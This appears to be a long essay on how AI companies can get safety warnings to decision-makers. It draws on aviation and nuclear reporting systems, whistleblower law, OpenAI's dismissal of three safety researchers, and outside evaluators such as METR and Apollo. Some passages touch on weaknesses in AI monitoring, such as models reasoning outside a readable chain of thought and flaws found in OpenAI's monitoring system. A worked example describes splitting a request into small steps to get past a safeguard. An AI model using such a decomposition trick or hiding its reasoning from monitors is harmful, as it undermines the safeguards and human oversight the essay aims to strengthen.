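In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington hit a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. AOPA's pilot guide *NASA ASRS Reports* traces the Aviation Safety Reporting System to the lack of information sharing that investigators found after a 1974 crash.

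The FAA, which regulates aviation, started its safety reporting programme in 1975 but soon handed the reports to NASA, which has no power to punish pilots. The FAA circular *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) describes what happens to a report.

1. A pilot, controller, mechanic or anyone else sends NASA a description of a hazard or mistake. A separate strip on the form carries the sender's name and contact details.
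2. NASA staff look for crimes and accidents. They send reports of crimes to the Justice Department and the FAA, and reports of accidents to the FAA and the accident investigators, with the names still attached.
3. For all other reports, staff can use the strip to contact the sender with questions. They then stamp it with the time, return it as a receipt and keep no copy.
4. They delete anything else that could identify the people involved. If the hazard is urgent, they alert the FAA promptly, and they publish findings from the reports periodically.

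NASA keeps the reporter's name confidential while it asks any questions about the report. It then returns the strip with the reporter's name, which makes the report anonymous, so NASA can no longer reveal who filed it.

The sender also gets limited immunity. The FAA does not use the reports to punish anyone, except in cases involving crimes or accidents. If it learns of a violation from another source, it can still record the violation, but it will not fine the person or suspend their licence if they meet four conditions:

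- The violation was inadvertent.
- It involved no crime or accident, and did not show that the person was unqualified or incompetent.
- The FAA has not found the person in violation during the previous five years.
- The person sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of when they should have noticed it.

The stamped strip proves that the sender met the deadline. AOPA notes that pilots often file a report to obtain this waiver, so the system doesn't depend on altruism, but the reports over-represent events for which pilots fear punishment. Fewer than 20% of reports enter the public database, according to the FAA's *Business Rules*, so a count of entries can't show how common a hazard is, though the entries can reveal that it exists.

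The FAA states that nobody has breached the confidentiality of the Aviation Safety Reporting System under NASA's management. The FAA helps fund the programme and has an interest in saying so, but its claim is easier to believe because NASA returns the identification strips to the people who file reports, which leaves few names to steal.

### Why this may not work in an AI company

NASA can remove a pilot's name from a report about a confusing runway sign, and the remaining facts could have come from almost anyone who landed there, because thousands of crews use the same airports and aircraft types. At an AI company, a report about one unreleased model might contain a detail known to only four people. Deleting that detail would protect the sender, but the report might then no longer describe the danger.

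Secrecy also limits who can learn from a report. Airlines can share a warning about a runway without helping a competitor, but a warning about how a new model was trained may reveal the method to competitors. Several organizations can often fix an aviation hazard, including the airport, the manufacturer and the FAA. Only the developer can change an unreleased model, so a neutral recipient like NASA would have to take the concern back to the company the employee was afraid of.

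The FAA's immunity protects a pilot from the regulator, but it does not stop an airline from dismissing him. A tester who finds a flaw in a model has usually broken no rule, so he needs protection from his employer rather than a waiver from a regulator.

### How nuclear regulators handle dissent

The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which oversees nuclear power plants, has a procedure for its own staff and contractors who think the agency has taken the wrong position. They work in a specialised field where colleagues know one another, which makes the NRC a closer comparison to an AI company than aviation is.

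Staff at the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) who disagree with an agency position are supposed to talk to their managers first. If the position is still a draft, they can record their disagreement through a separate process. Once it is official, they can submit a *differing professional opinion*. The NRC (2023) revised the directive for these submissions partly in response to a study of reprisals against staff.

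1. The employee states in writing what the agency's position is, why it is wrong, what could happen if nothing changes and what the alternatives are. She can also suggest panel members.
2. A programme manager screens the submission within about 10 business days and may arrange a meeting to settle the matter quickly.
3. If that fails, a panel normally of three reviews it, including one person from her list if she gave one. The chair cannot be her supervisor or her supervisor's superior.
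4. The panel agrees a written summary of the issues with her before investigating. It is not supposed to consider her qualifications or motives.
5. A senior official reads the panel's report and gives her a decision with reasons. He does not have to follow the panel.
6. If she is an NRC employee, she can appeal to the agency's top manager or, in some cases, to the commissioners. Contractors cannot.

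Having the employee who raised a concern agree to its summary is a good defence against filtering, because they would notice if "the pump may fail in an earthquake" became "questions about maintenance". The duty to give reasons also makes it harder to dismiss a concern without answering it.

An NRC employee who wants confidentiality can give an unsigned statement to a manager who agrees to act for her and relay messages. The NRC warns that this may not always protect her identity, partly because the public can request agency records. The agency sends anonymous submissions to other offices because a panel can't agree on a summary with someone it can't reach.

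The agency aims to decide within 135 business days and to settle an appeal within another 77, about 10 months in all. That schedule is too slow for most AI releases, but senior officials can act sooner if the danger is immediate. A company that copied the procedure would also need to let staff use it before a release.

The outcomes are mixed. In 2017 inspectors recorded five violations at the Cooper plant in Nebraska, and an NRC employee objected that no regulation covered the issues. The panel agreed with the employee, according to the Union of Concerned Scientists' *Obstruction of Injustice*. Employees can therefore use the procedure to argue that the agency has been too strict, as well as to call for more caution.

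The Union of Concerned Scientists' *NRC's Decision Making* criticises another case, in which an employee objected to the agency's decision to let the Palo Verde plant in Arizona keep running with an emergency generator out of service. Management appointed one of his candidates and three of its own to the panel reviewing his objection, and a majority sided with management. The approval may have been right, so the vote doesn't prove bias, but a dissenter who loses such a vote has little reason to trust it. A company could avoid this problem by letting each side choose one panel member and having those two choose the chair.

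### What 100 industrial managers said

Formal channels are of little use if managers don't want the information. Chernov, Ayoub and colleagues (2023), in *Averting Disaster Before It Strikes*, interviewed 100 executives at various levels in 65 companies that run critical infrastructure, such as power stations, oil fields and chemical plants. When asked who creates a climate in which people can't talk about problems, 97 mostly blamed managers and none mostly blamed employees. The table gives the five most common explanations on each side.

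| Why managers do not want to hear | Share | Why employees do not report | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repairs would be expensive and threaten targets | 58% | They fear blame and punishment | 63% |
| The problem may expose their own past mistakes | 38% | They fear for their income and career | 48% |
| They would have to solve it | 36% | They follow the company's culture | 43% |
| They expect employees to solve it | 28% | They fear damaging relationships | 32% |
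| Not knowing may protect them from liability | 27% | They fear having to solve it themselves | 27% |

Fear of punishment is much more prominent here than among the part-time MBA students who explained their own silence to Milliken and colleagues. One reason may be that people can lose their jobs more easily over a problem at a refinery than over a complaint about a colleague. Another is that most of these executives were explaining why other people keep quiet. They may be right, but their accounts are less direct evidence.

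A confidential channel would address only some of these reasons. It could reduce fear, but it would not help employees who do not understand the risks, a problem mentioned in 22% of executives' answers. It also would not help much if the manager receiving the report would rather not know. A dated record of receipt might help in that case, because the manager could no longer claim ignorance.

Chernov and colleagues made ten recommendations based on the interviews. They said that owners should accept lower short-term profits, and that senior managers should rank risks so that they hear about the critical ones quickly, then pay to fix those. They also recommended using several reporting channels at once, including site visits, phone apps and anonymous helplines. In their view, managers should protect the people who report problems, answer every report even if the repair has to wait, and look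 for faults in the organisation before punishing individuals. Most interviewees thought public thanks worked better than cash as a reward for reporting.

The handbook warns that asking only shop-floor workers about critical risks may produce more noise, because the middle managers who run a site often know more about it. A company that follows the usual idea of bypassing these managers could lose its best-informed reporters.

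A large industrial company then tried the recommendations at four sites. More than 400 managers and employees took part, many of them in seminars. Within a few months, staff had told senior management about 104 lesser problems and seven risks that they thought could cause deaths, long shutdowns or serious environmental damage. Management dealt quickly with all seven risks, and most of the lesser problems have been resolved.

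The project's results show that staff knew about serious dangers and would report them when senior managers asked and responded. They are weaker evidence that any particular reporting channel works, because the company introduced several changes together and the handbook's summary describes no comparison sites. The people who designed the project also reported its results, and nobody can confirm that the seven risks would have led to accidents. Senior managers had agreed to the project in advance, so the project provides little evidence about companies whose leaders don't want to hear about dangers.

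### Do internal hotlines prevent trouble?

In the United States, the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 made public companies set up internal reporting systems. *Evidence on the Use and Efficacy of Internal Whistleblowing Systems* (Stubben and Welch, 2020) analysed nearly two million reports from more than 1,000 companies. Companies with more reports later had fewer lawsuits and government fines, and paid smaller amounts.

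In an earlier version of the research, a one-standard-deviation increase in use of the system, roughly the difference between a typical company and a fairly active one, was associated with 3.8% fewer lawsuits and 9.1% lower settlements the next year, according to Ethical Systems' *New Evidence in Favor of Active Internal Whistleblowing*. Over three years, the figures were 6.9% and 20.4%, according to NAVEX Global (2018), which sells the hotlines and supplied the data.

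Companies with more internal reports may face fewer lawsuits because their managers learn of problems early and fix them. Stubben and Welch (2018), in *Internal Whistleblowing's Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements*, compare such a company to a family in which a teenager brings problems to the dinner table. Good management could also explain the link, since it could lead to both more reports and fewer lawsuits.

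Suppose 50 well-run companies each receive 20 hotline reports and face 4 lawsuits a year, while 50 badly run ones each receive 10 reports and face 6 lawsuits. Suppose also that the hotlines have no effect on lawsuits. The companies with twice as many reports still have a third fewer lawsuits, and a researcher who can't measure how well the companies are run might credit the hotlines.

Statistical controls can adjust only for measured differences between companies. Welch told the law firm Constantine Cannon that companies with more reports tend to be older and more profitable, which suggests that they differ in other ways too. To separate the explanations, researchers would need something close to an experiment, such as a company introducing the same hotline at randomly chosen sites.

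About 55% of the reports concerned personnel issues such as harassment and discrimination, and only 8.1% concerned workplace safety. Stubben and Welch could not read what employees wrote, so they could not tell a trivial complaint from a warning of disaster. A drop in harassment lawsuits would be good, but it wouldn't show that a hotline can stop a dangerous product.

The research gives executives a reason not to treat an absence of reports as good news. NAVEX Global describes leadership teams that aimed to receive no reports at all, which is easy if employees don't know the reporting system exists. If reports double, either problems have doubled or employees have become twice as willing to report them, and an executive has to find out which before judging the manager.

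### The law for AI companies

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, is the first US state law to protect employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier AI. Starting in August 2026, the AI Act extends the European Union's existing whistleblower directive to cover breaches of the act.

| | California's SB 53 | EU whistleblower directive |
|---|---|---|
| Who is protected | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Employees, contractors, job applicants and former staff |
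| What they can report | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a breach of the law's rules for AI developers | A breach of the AI Act or other listed EU laws |
| Whom they can tell | The state attorney general, federal authorities, a superior, or a covered colleague with authority to deal with it | An internal channel or a public authority, and in limited cases the public |
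| What they hear back | Monthly updates from the company's anonymous channel | An acknowledgement within 7 days and feedback within three months after that |

SB 53 requires developers with annual revenue above $500 million to provide an anonymous channel for employees to report concerns. They must share the reports and their responses with officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out anyone accused in a report. This gives directors information that the chief executive can't block. But quarterly updates could easily arrive after the release they concern, and managers still write the responses.

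The companies also have their own policies. In its October 2024 scaling policy, Anthropic promised that staff could anonymously report breaches of the policy to its Responsible Scaling Officer, or go to directors if the report concerned him. OpenAI, which has an anonymous hotline, published its policy on raising concerns the same month. Such policies can cover more than the law does, but the company usually decides whether a report qualifies and whether anyone has retaliated.

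Many serious concerns fall outside these protections. SB 53 defines a catastrophic risk as one that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The break-in at the Australian Medicare portal fell far below that threshold. An OpenAI employee who had written to Services Australia in August, while the company was still gathering facts, would probably have had no protection under SB 53, because a foreign agency is not on its list of recipients. An engineer who discovers a danger outside her own job may not be a covered employee, although a general California law protects workers who report suspected legal violations.

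The EU directive covers more people, but it protects them only if they report a breach of the law. A researcher who thinks a legal design will make future models uncontrollable has nothing to report under it. Someone working in San Francisco might also find it hard to enforce EU protection against an American employer.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* gives the date as October 1, 2026. The fullest account is a Wall Street Journal article, which Hindustan Times republished as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*.

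Current models often write out their reasoning in a *chain of thought*, which people can read to see what a model is planning. The researchers worried about new designs that would do more of this reasoning where people can't read it. During the summer Ryan Greenblatt, then at the nonprofit Redwood Research, drafted a proposal for companies to avoid such designs. Balesni posted it in an internal channel whose members included OpenAI's chief scientist. By August he and others had written their own version, and he says he discussed it with a board member and a senior executive.

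The concern therefore reached, without a special channel, people who could act on it. The trouble arose over contact with outsiders. Balesni says he shared the proposal with Greenblatt after removing company secrets, and that OpenAI had authorised him to discuss it. Korbak was working with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, on its investigation of the Hugging Face attack. METR had hired Greenblatt to help, and Korbak communicated with him through OpenAI's messaging system and Signal, an encrypted app.

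On September 1, the news site The Information reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a technique that revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI began looking for the source of the leak. Its security staff asked the three researchers to unlock their personal phones and found that some had set their Signal chats with an outside researcher to delete automatically. A week later, the company dismissed all three.

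| Question | OpenAI's account | The researchers' account |
|---|---|---|
| What was the reason? | They broke clear policies on sensitive information | They had contact with outside safety organisations |
| Did they share secrets? | It found a "significant breach of trust" but has given no details | No, and nobody told them in writing what they had mishandled |
| Did the Signal chats matter? | The company had not approved Signal, but this was not the only reason | Disappearing messages are ordinary security practice |
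| What about Wang's access to an executive's email? | The access itself was not a problem | The company gave this as her reason, though she had asked it to remove the access and reported opening an email by mistake |

In its October 9 statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, OpenAI said it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns and was "extremely forgiving" of good-faith mistakes. Balesni says in Associated Press' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) that he believes the company dismissed the three researchers for putting safety above its near-term interests. He has also been less certain, saying in The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats* that part of him wished it had been only a badly run investigation "mixed with paranoia and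 lack of sleep".

Outsiders can't tell who is right. The timing slightly favours OpenAI, because the investigation followed a leak and not the proposal, which had circulated for weeks. Greenblatt denies giving confidential information to reporters, and OpenAI has not published evidence that any of the three did. Even a sincere search for the leak would probably have led to people who had campaigned for the same cause, as all three had, because they were the most likely to be talking to Greenblatt.

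### Would the law have protected them?

If Balesni's job included managing the risk of critical incidents, SB 53 might cover his conversation with a senior executive. He would still have to show reasonable cause to believe that OpenAI's activities posed a specific and substantial danger, and a proposal about designs that the industry might adopt later could easily fail that test. If he met it and showed that the conversation contributed to his dismissal, OpenAI would have to prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed him anyway for legitimate reasons, which could include a real breach of its rules on secrets.

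The law offers much less protection for the conduct OpenAI says it objected to. Neither Greenblatt nor METR is a public authority or a superior, so SB 53 does not protect an employee who shares information with them, even if the company invited METR to investigate. Korbak could therefore have been doing the job OpenAI assigned him without statutory protection for how he did it.

Even if the dismissals were justified, they can also discourage other employees from raising concerns, because colleagues know that three outspoken researchers lost their jobs but cannot see the evidence behind the decisions. According to Hindustan Times, Korbak told the Wall Street Journal that former colleagues were now afraid to talk to third parties or raise safety concerns. This account is second-hand and comes from someone with a grievance, but it is consistent with research on organisational silence.

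### Keeping secrets while allowing outside contact

OpenAI has good reasons to protect its designs. Some of its employees had warned for years that foreign governments could steal its technology, and a company that took those warnings seriously would have to investigate leaks and enforce its rules. An employee's belief that sharing information would help safety isn't enough to justify sharing it, because he may be wrong about which details would help a competitor or a spy.

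But a complete ban on outside contact would leave employees with only the channels that managers control. Companies and employees have also disagreed before about what counts as a secret. Silicon's *OpenAI Fires Two Researchers Over Information Leaks* reported that OpenAI dismissed Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov in April 2024 over alleged leaks. Aschenbrenner said he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. More than two years later, Korbak was still asking for clear rules on how staff may deal with auditors.

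Anthropic has tried to write such a rule. Under its agreement with METR, employees should share information with METR's staff, except for certain categories, such as model architectures. Employees therefore know in advance what they may share. But the rule would not have solved the problem at OpenAI, because the researchers' concern was about architectures. If the most secret part of a model is also the dangerous part, somebody independent has to be allowed to see it, perhaps on the company's premises and under a duty of confidentiality.

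OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors in November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a commentary by thezvi, reports that one of them, Apollo Research, can't publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Apollo may say publicly that OpenAI refused to confirm something. These terms let employees speak to Apollo without making a secret public, but an employee who is the only possible source of a finding may still fear that a request for confirmation will identify her.

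Disappearing messages may have protected Korbak's conversations from hackers, but they also destroyed the best evidence of what he had said, which made the dispute harder for both sides to settle. An approved channel that kept a sealed copy with a third party would have given him proof of what he sent and when, like a pilot's stamped strip. If he had shared a secret, OpenAI could have used the same record to show an independent reviewer why it dismissed him.

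## Briefing rules and outside checks

A confidential channel works only when somebody decides to use it, whereas a briefing rule applies to every decision. Under the rule, a tester who finds a flaw needs no special courage to bring it to the chief executive's attention.

| Rule | What it prevents |
|---|---|
| List every planned test before testing starts, then report every test that staff run, including failures and unplanned tests | Omission |
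| Put a number beside every word for probability | Softening |
| Attach a short statement from the technical team that nobody else may edit | Filtering, including uncertainty absorption |
| Hear the case against going ahead before anyone fixes a date | Sequencing |
| Record who disagreed and what would reopen the decision | Dismissing a warning without answering it |

The best evidence for the list of tests comes from medicine. Drug companies that want approval in the United States have to tell the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) about their trials before running them, so the agency knows about trials that never appear in a journal. *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews, Linardatos and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's records of 74 trials with what journals had published. The FDA considered 38 of the trials positive,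 and journals had published 37 of those. Journals never published 22 of the other 36 trials, and published 11 in a form that made them look positive. A doctor who read every published trial would have thought that 94% had succeeded, while the FDA considered 51% of all 74 trials positive.

The regulator could see the difference because it knew about the trials before anyone knew the results. Staff at a company could file their list of planned tests with someone outside the project, such as the board's secretary, before the first test. An executive can then count how many results are missing from a report. The executive can't tell from the list whether the tests were too easy, so the team should also estimate what share of flawed models each test would catch.

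Wintle and colleagues found experimentally that readers understood official probability terms about twice as often when the numerical range appeared next to the term. For a rare disaster, briefers have to give a specific figure, such as 1.5%, and say how much evidence it rests on.

The evidence for giving managers an unedited statement from the engineers comes from accidents, not experiments. Within an hour of the Columbia engineers' briefing, their main reason to distrust their foam calculation had dropped out of the discussion. A page in their own words might have kept the managers aware of it. One page is enough for a team to state what it tested, what it does not know and what it would do. But a team can report only what it believes, and Columbia's engineers were themselves mistaken.

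### Giving each side an advocate

In *The Case for Multiple Advocacy in Making Foreign Policy*, political scientist Alexander George (1972) argued that a president should hear advocates of different options debate in front of him. Advisers who settle their differences beforehand give him a single recommendation and hide what they disagreed about. George set three conditions for such a debate.

1. No side has far more influence, information, skill or staff than the others.
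2. The president takes part and makes sure the debate is fair.
3. There is enough time to argue properly.

He also wanted a "custodian" to strengthen the weaker side and find someone to argue for any option that lacked a supporter. The custodian should not promote a policy of his own, which would rule out a head of safety who runs the meeting while defending a recommendation.

The argument the night before the Challenger launch met none of the three conditions. The engineers were arguing with their employer's most important customer, the officials at the top of the launch chain were not on the call, and there were only a few hours to prepare. People did argue on both sides, so a company can't assume a debate was useful just because it took place.

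In *Advocates* (1999), the economists Mathias Dewatripont and Jean Tirole argued that opposed advocates can also be cheaper than one neutral investigator. Suppose a company's investigator can look for evidence in favour of a release, evidence against it, or both. Each search takes 1 unit of effort and succeeds 40% of the time. The company can't see how hard he looks, so it pays him a bonus only if he settles the question by finding evidence on one side and none on the other.

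If he searches on one side only, he has a 40% chance of the bonus. If he searches on both, the chance is

2 × 0.4 × 0.6 = 48%

The second search raises his chance of earning the bonus by only 8 percentage points, because it often turns up evidence that cancels out what the first one found. The bonus therefore has to be at least 1/0.08 = 12.5 units to make the second search worth his effort. The company then pays 0.48 × 12.5 = 6 units on average for 2 units of work.

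Suppose the company hires two advocates and gives each a bonus only when his own side wins, which happens 0.4 × 0.6 = 24% of the time. A bonus of about 4.2 units is enough to make each of them search, and the company pays an average of 2 units in total. If each search succeeded 60% of the time, a second search would lower a single investigator's chance of a bonus from 60% to 48%, so no bonus of this kind would make him do it. The investigator would also gain by hiding one side's evidence whenever he found evidence for both.

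The argument assumes that the decision-maker can check the evidence and that the company cannot pay for it directly. The second assumption often fails for software, because a company can pay for each flaw that someone demonstrates. But many worries about a model are not demonstrated flaws, and for those the incentives usually favor release, because the product team gains from it and few people's careers benefit from a delay.

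### Devil's advocates and premortems

A company that has no dissenter can appoint a *devil's advocate*, who argues against the plan regardless of what he thinks. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared sincere dissent with three kinds of devil's advocate, which differed in what the group knew about the person's real opinion. Groups with a sincere dissenter came up with more solutions, and better ones, than groups with any of the three.

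*Improving Decision Making by Means of Dissent* (Nemeth, Connell, Rogers and Brown, 2001) reports a related experiment in which people who had heard a devil's advocate tended to think of more arguments for the view they already held. They may have felt that they had considered the other side.

Appointing a devil's advocate still seems better than having no opposition. In the meta-analysis *Effects of Devil's Advocacy and Dialectical Inquiry on Decision Making*, Schwenk (1990) found that devil's advocacy led to better decisions than relying on one expert's recommendation. The results were less clear for *dialectical inquiry*, in which people debate the plan against a rival plan based on opposite assumptions. These findings are compatible with those of Nemeth and colleagues, who compared the devil's advocate with a sincere dissenter rather than a lone expert.

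Structured disagreement can be unpleasant. Schweiger, Sandberg and Ragan (1986) compared dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy with ordinary consensus-seeking. Groups using either method of structured disagreement made better recommendations, but members of the consensus groups were more satisfied and more eager to work together again. Most of this research used students and invented business problems, so nobody risked a career by disagreeing. An executive should first look for someone who really objects, and appoint a devil's advocate only if she can't find such a person.

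In a *premortem*, the leader tells the team to imagine that the project has already failed. Everyone spends a few minutes writing down reasons for the failure, then takes turns reading them out. Psychologist Gary Klein, who popularised the method in *Performing a Project Premortem* (2007), argued that it makes people feel safe mentioning problems they would otherwise keep to themselves. Writing alone first should also help with hidden profiles, because people can write down facts that only they know before the group starts discussing what everybody knows.

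*Back to the Future* (Mitchell, Russo and Pennington, 1989) found that people gave more reasons for an event when they treated it as certain. Being sure of the event mattered more than imagining it in the past. Klein cited these experiments when he wrote that imagining an event has already happened makes people 30% better at correctly identifying the reasons for it, but the researchers did not test whether the reasons were correct.

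Veinott, Klein and Wiggins (2010) tested the premortem by asking 178 people to assess a university's plan for a flu epidemic. Confidence in the plan fell further after a premortem than after listing its advantages and disadvantages or only criticising it. This drop is useful if people start out overconfident, but a mistake if the plan was sound. A premortem takes about an hour, so modest evidence is enough to justify trying one.

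### What outside evaluators may see and publish

An outside evaluator can give directors and governments a second source of information, as long as the executives whose decisions are under review do not control what the evaluator writes. On October 15, 2026, Anthropic announced that it had begun giving a METR team access similar to an employee's. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the aim as closing the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own.

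Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessors, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. Their METR colleagues who work on other Anthropic projects can't see the six employees' work, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. Anthropic's other evaluators have fewer rights. For example, SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit that is reviewing a chapter of the company's August Risk Report, needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

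Earlier in 2026, METR had worked at OpenAI under tighter restrictions.

| Arrangement | Access | Control over publication |
|---|---|---|
| METR's evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, June | The model, including its raw chain of thought, and answers to a questionnaire | OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text |
| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July 21 to August 11 | Internal code, documents and some technical staff | OpenAI could redact the summary, and the evaluators could not reveal the redactions |
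| METR at Anthropic, from October | Most internal systems, but no customer data, legally privileged material or model architecture | Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, from November | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, and approved staff | OpenAI can request redactions, and Apollo can explain how they affect its conclusions |

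METR disclosed the first set of restrictions itself, in a note at the top of its evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). In the July pilot, METR and Redwood each sent one researcher, who worked on OpenAI's devices with an escort. OpenAI received a 61-page report on flaws in its monitoring system and the public received a broad summary, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. Redacting trade secrets makes sense when competitors might read a report, but not when the readers are the company's own directors, so OpenAI's directors should ask for all 61 pages.

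Even a good evaluator may soften its own report. OpenAI at first gave METR and Redwood two days on site to investigate the attack on Hugging Face. This grew to six days over three visits, and the fuller set of transcripts arrived only on the last one, according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The two groups then edited the report's structure, emphasis and tone in response to OpenAI's comments. They said that, apart from redactions, nothing important to their conclusions had been removed. But they also said their choices reflected a worry about discouraging developers from inviting outsiders in after serious incidents. Evaluators have a milder version of the employee's fear, because one that embarrasses its host may not be invited back.

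METR has nevertheless published conclusions that a company would not welcome. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the section of Anthropic's February Risk Report on AI models that automate research and wrote that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. One reason was that a survey of how people used the models provided little evidence about the overall risk, partly because of its sample size. A director who read only the Risk Report would have seen the survey without that objection. In an earlier review, METR checked the redactions in an Anthropic report and found them justified on balance and accurately marked, which no outside reader could have established.

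Outside reviews can arrive too late for the decision they concern. METR published its reviews of two sections of Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report on October 20 and November 5. The reviews could inform later decisions, including whether to withdraw a model, but not decisions made in August.

### OpenAI's four assessors

In September Sam Altman promised outside evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI. Two months later the company announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo has a team of six there for four months. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week stay to examine the company's own tests for behaviour such as deception.

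Sydney Von Arx, founder of a safety research group, says in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that none of the assessors can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on an approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. An unlisted tester whose manager has dropped his finding would therefore have to reveal himself to OpenAI before he could explain it to Apollo. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to others, and that it expects to deepen these relationships.

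The question that matters most to a board is whether OpenAI follows its own safety practices and commitments. As thezvi points out, none of the four assessments checks this. Transluce and OpenAI intend to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, which would come much closer because it would include information on how test results affect release decisions.

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's right to publicly explain the limits of its work as essential to the agreement. Insisting on this right is sensible, because readers who know which questions Apollo could not investigate will not take the absence of findings on them as reassurance.

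### Who chooses, who pays and who can end the arrangement

At both companies, management chooses the evaluators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) adds that in many cases OpenAI also approves the individual researchers and decides which of its staff they can meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.)

Payment arrangements vary more. METR accepts no compensation for its evaluations, although companies give it access and free use of their models, according to METR's *Featured Research*. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites* reports that METR had recently raised commitments of about $71 million and that its funding comes from individuals, charitable foundations and public bodies. METR therefore doesn't depend on Anthropic's money, though it still needs the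 company's permission to do its work.

Accenture owns Faculty, one of Anthropic's evaluators, and Tom's Hardware reports that Accenture and Anthropic have each committed at least $1 billion to developing new safeguards together. Under Anthropic's own criteria, evaluators should not depend on the company financially. Goodfire's work at OpenAI is closer to consulting, since its main audience is OpenAI's own researchers, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*.

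An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat shows how much these arrangements can matter. Factories there had to have auditors measure their pollution, and they chose and paid the auditors themselves. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, had independent teams repeat the measurements. The auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on airborne particles, but the figure was 59% in the repeat measurements.

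The researchers randomly chose a group of factories, assigned auditors to them at random, paid the auditors a fixed fee from a common fund, and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then reduced their pollution. Because the researchers changed several things at once, nobody can say which one mattered most. A pollution reading is also easier to recheck than a judgement about an AI model. But the experiment is much better evidence than anything available about AI evaluators, and it suggests that a company should not choose its own auditor.

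Illinois will make annual audits compulsory from 2028. A legal duty prevents a company from opting out of scrutiny, as it can under a voluntary agreement. But the duty alone does not make the auditor independent, because a company that can replace its auditor with a more lenient one still has much of the influence that the factories had. Annual audits are also too infrequent to inform every release, and are better suited to checking whether staff keep the list of tests and whether the unedited statements reach the board.

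### One release, before and after

In the invented company from earlier, a tester finds on Monday that splitting a request into small steps gets past a safeguard. The table compares the briefing the chief executive might have received by Friday with one that follows the rules.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Tests | The model passed every planned test | 10 planned, 10 run, 10 passed; 1 unplanned test failed |
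| The safeguard | Minor robustness issues, being addressed | Splitting a request gets past it in 6 of 20 attempts, and nobody knows why |
| Chance of a serious flaw | Not stated | About 5.7%, from experience with similar models |
| Options | Release or cancel | Release, repair first or cancel |
| Case against | None | One page by the tester, unedited |
| Release date | Friday, already promised to customers | None until the board has voted |

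The first version leads her to release the model, as before. Under the rules, the decision goes as follows.

1. Before testing starts, the head of testing files the list of ten tests with the board's secretary.
2. On Monday the tester adds his unplanned test to the list and writes his page.
3. On Tuesday the team holds a premortem. A sales manager writes that a customer plans to give the model access to sensitive networks, which the tester did not know. The team now thinks that a flaw would lose 99 units instead of 49, so the threshold falls from 2% to 1%.
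4. On Wednesday the product manager argues for release and the tester argues against it. The chief executive keeps her own opinion to herself until both have finished.
5. On Thursday she compares the options. Releasing now is worth 1 − 100 × 0.057 = −4.7 units on average, and cancelling is worth nothing. Two weeks of repairs would lose 0.1 units and cut the chance of a flaw to 0.5%, so repairing first is worth 1 − 100 × 0.005 − 0.1 = 0.4 units. She orders the repairs.
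6. Two weeks later the tester tries the trick 60 times and it never works. If it still worked one time in twenty, 60 failures in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. An outside evaluator repeats the test and writes to the directors directly.
7. The board votes to release the model. One director votes against, because nobody has tried the trick in other languages. The minutes record her reason and state that the company will suspend the model the same day if anyone gets the trick to work.

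The premortem changed the threshold but not the probability. An accurate report that covered only the safeguard could still have left the executive using the wrong threshold.

### The cost in time, and how to get around the rules

In this example the premortem and the debate add two days, which lose about 0.014 units if two weeks of delay lose 0.1. With the original loss of 49 units, getting findings like the tester's to the executive was worth about 0.2 units per decision. The rules are therefore worth the delay if such findings would otherwise go missing more than about 7% of the time, and the earlier chain of four managers lost 59% of warnings.

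Waiting is sometimes dangerous, for example when a release fixes a flaw that attackers are already using. The company could then keep the list of tests and the one-page statement, which take an hour or two, and hold the debate after the release.

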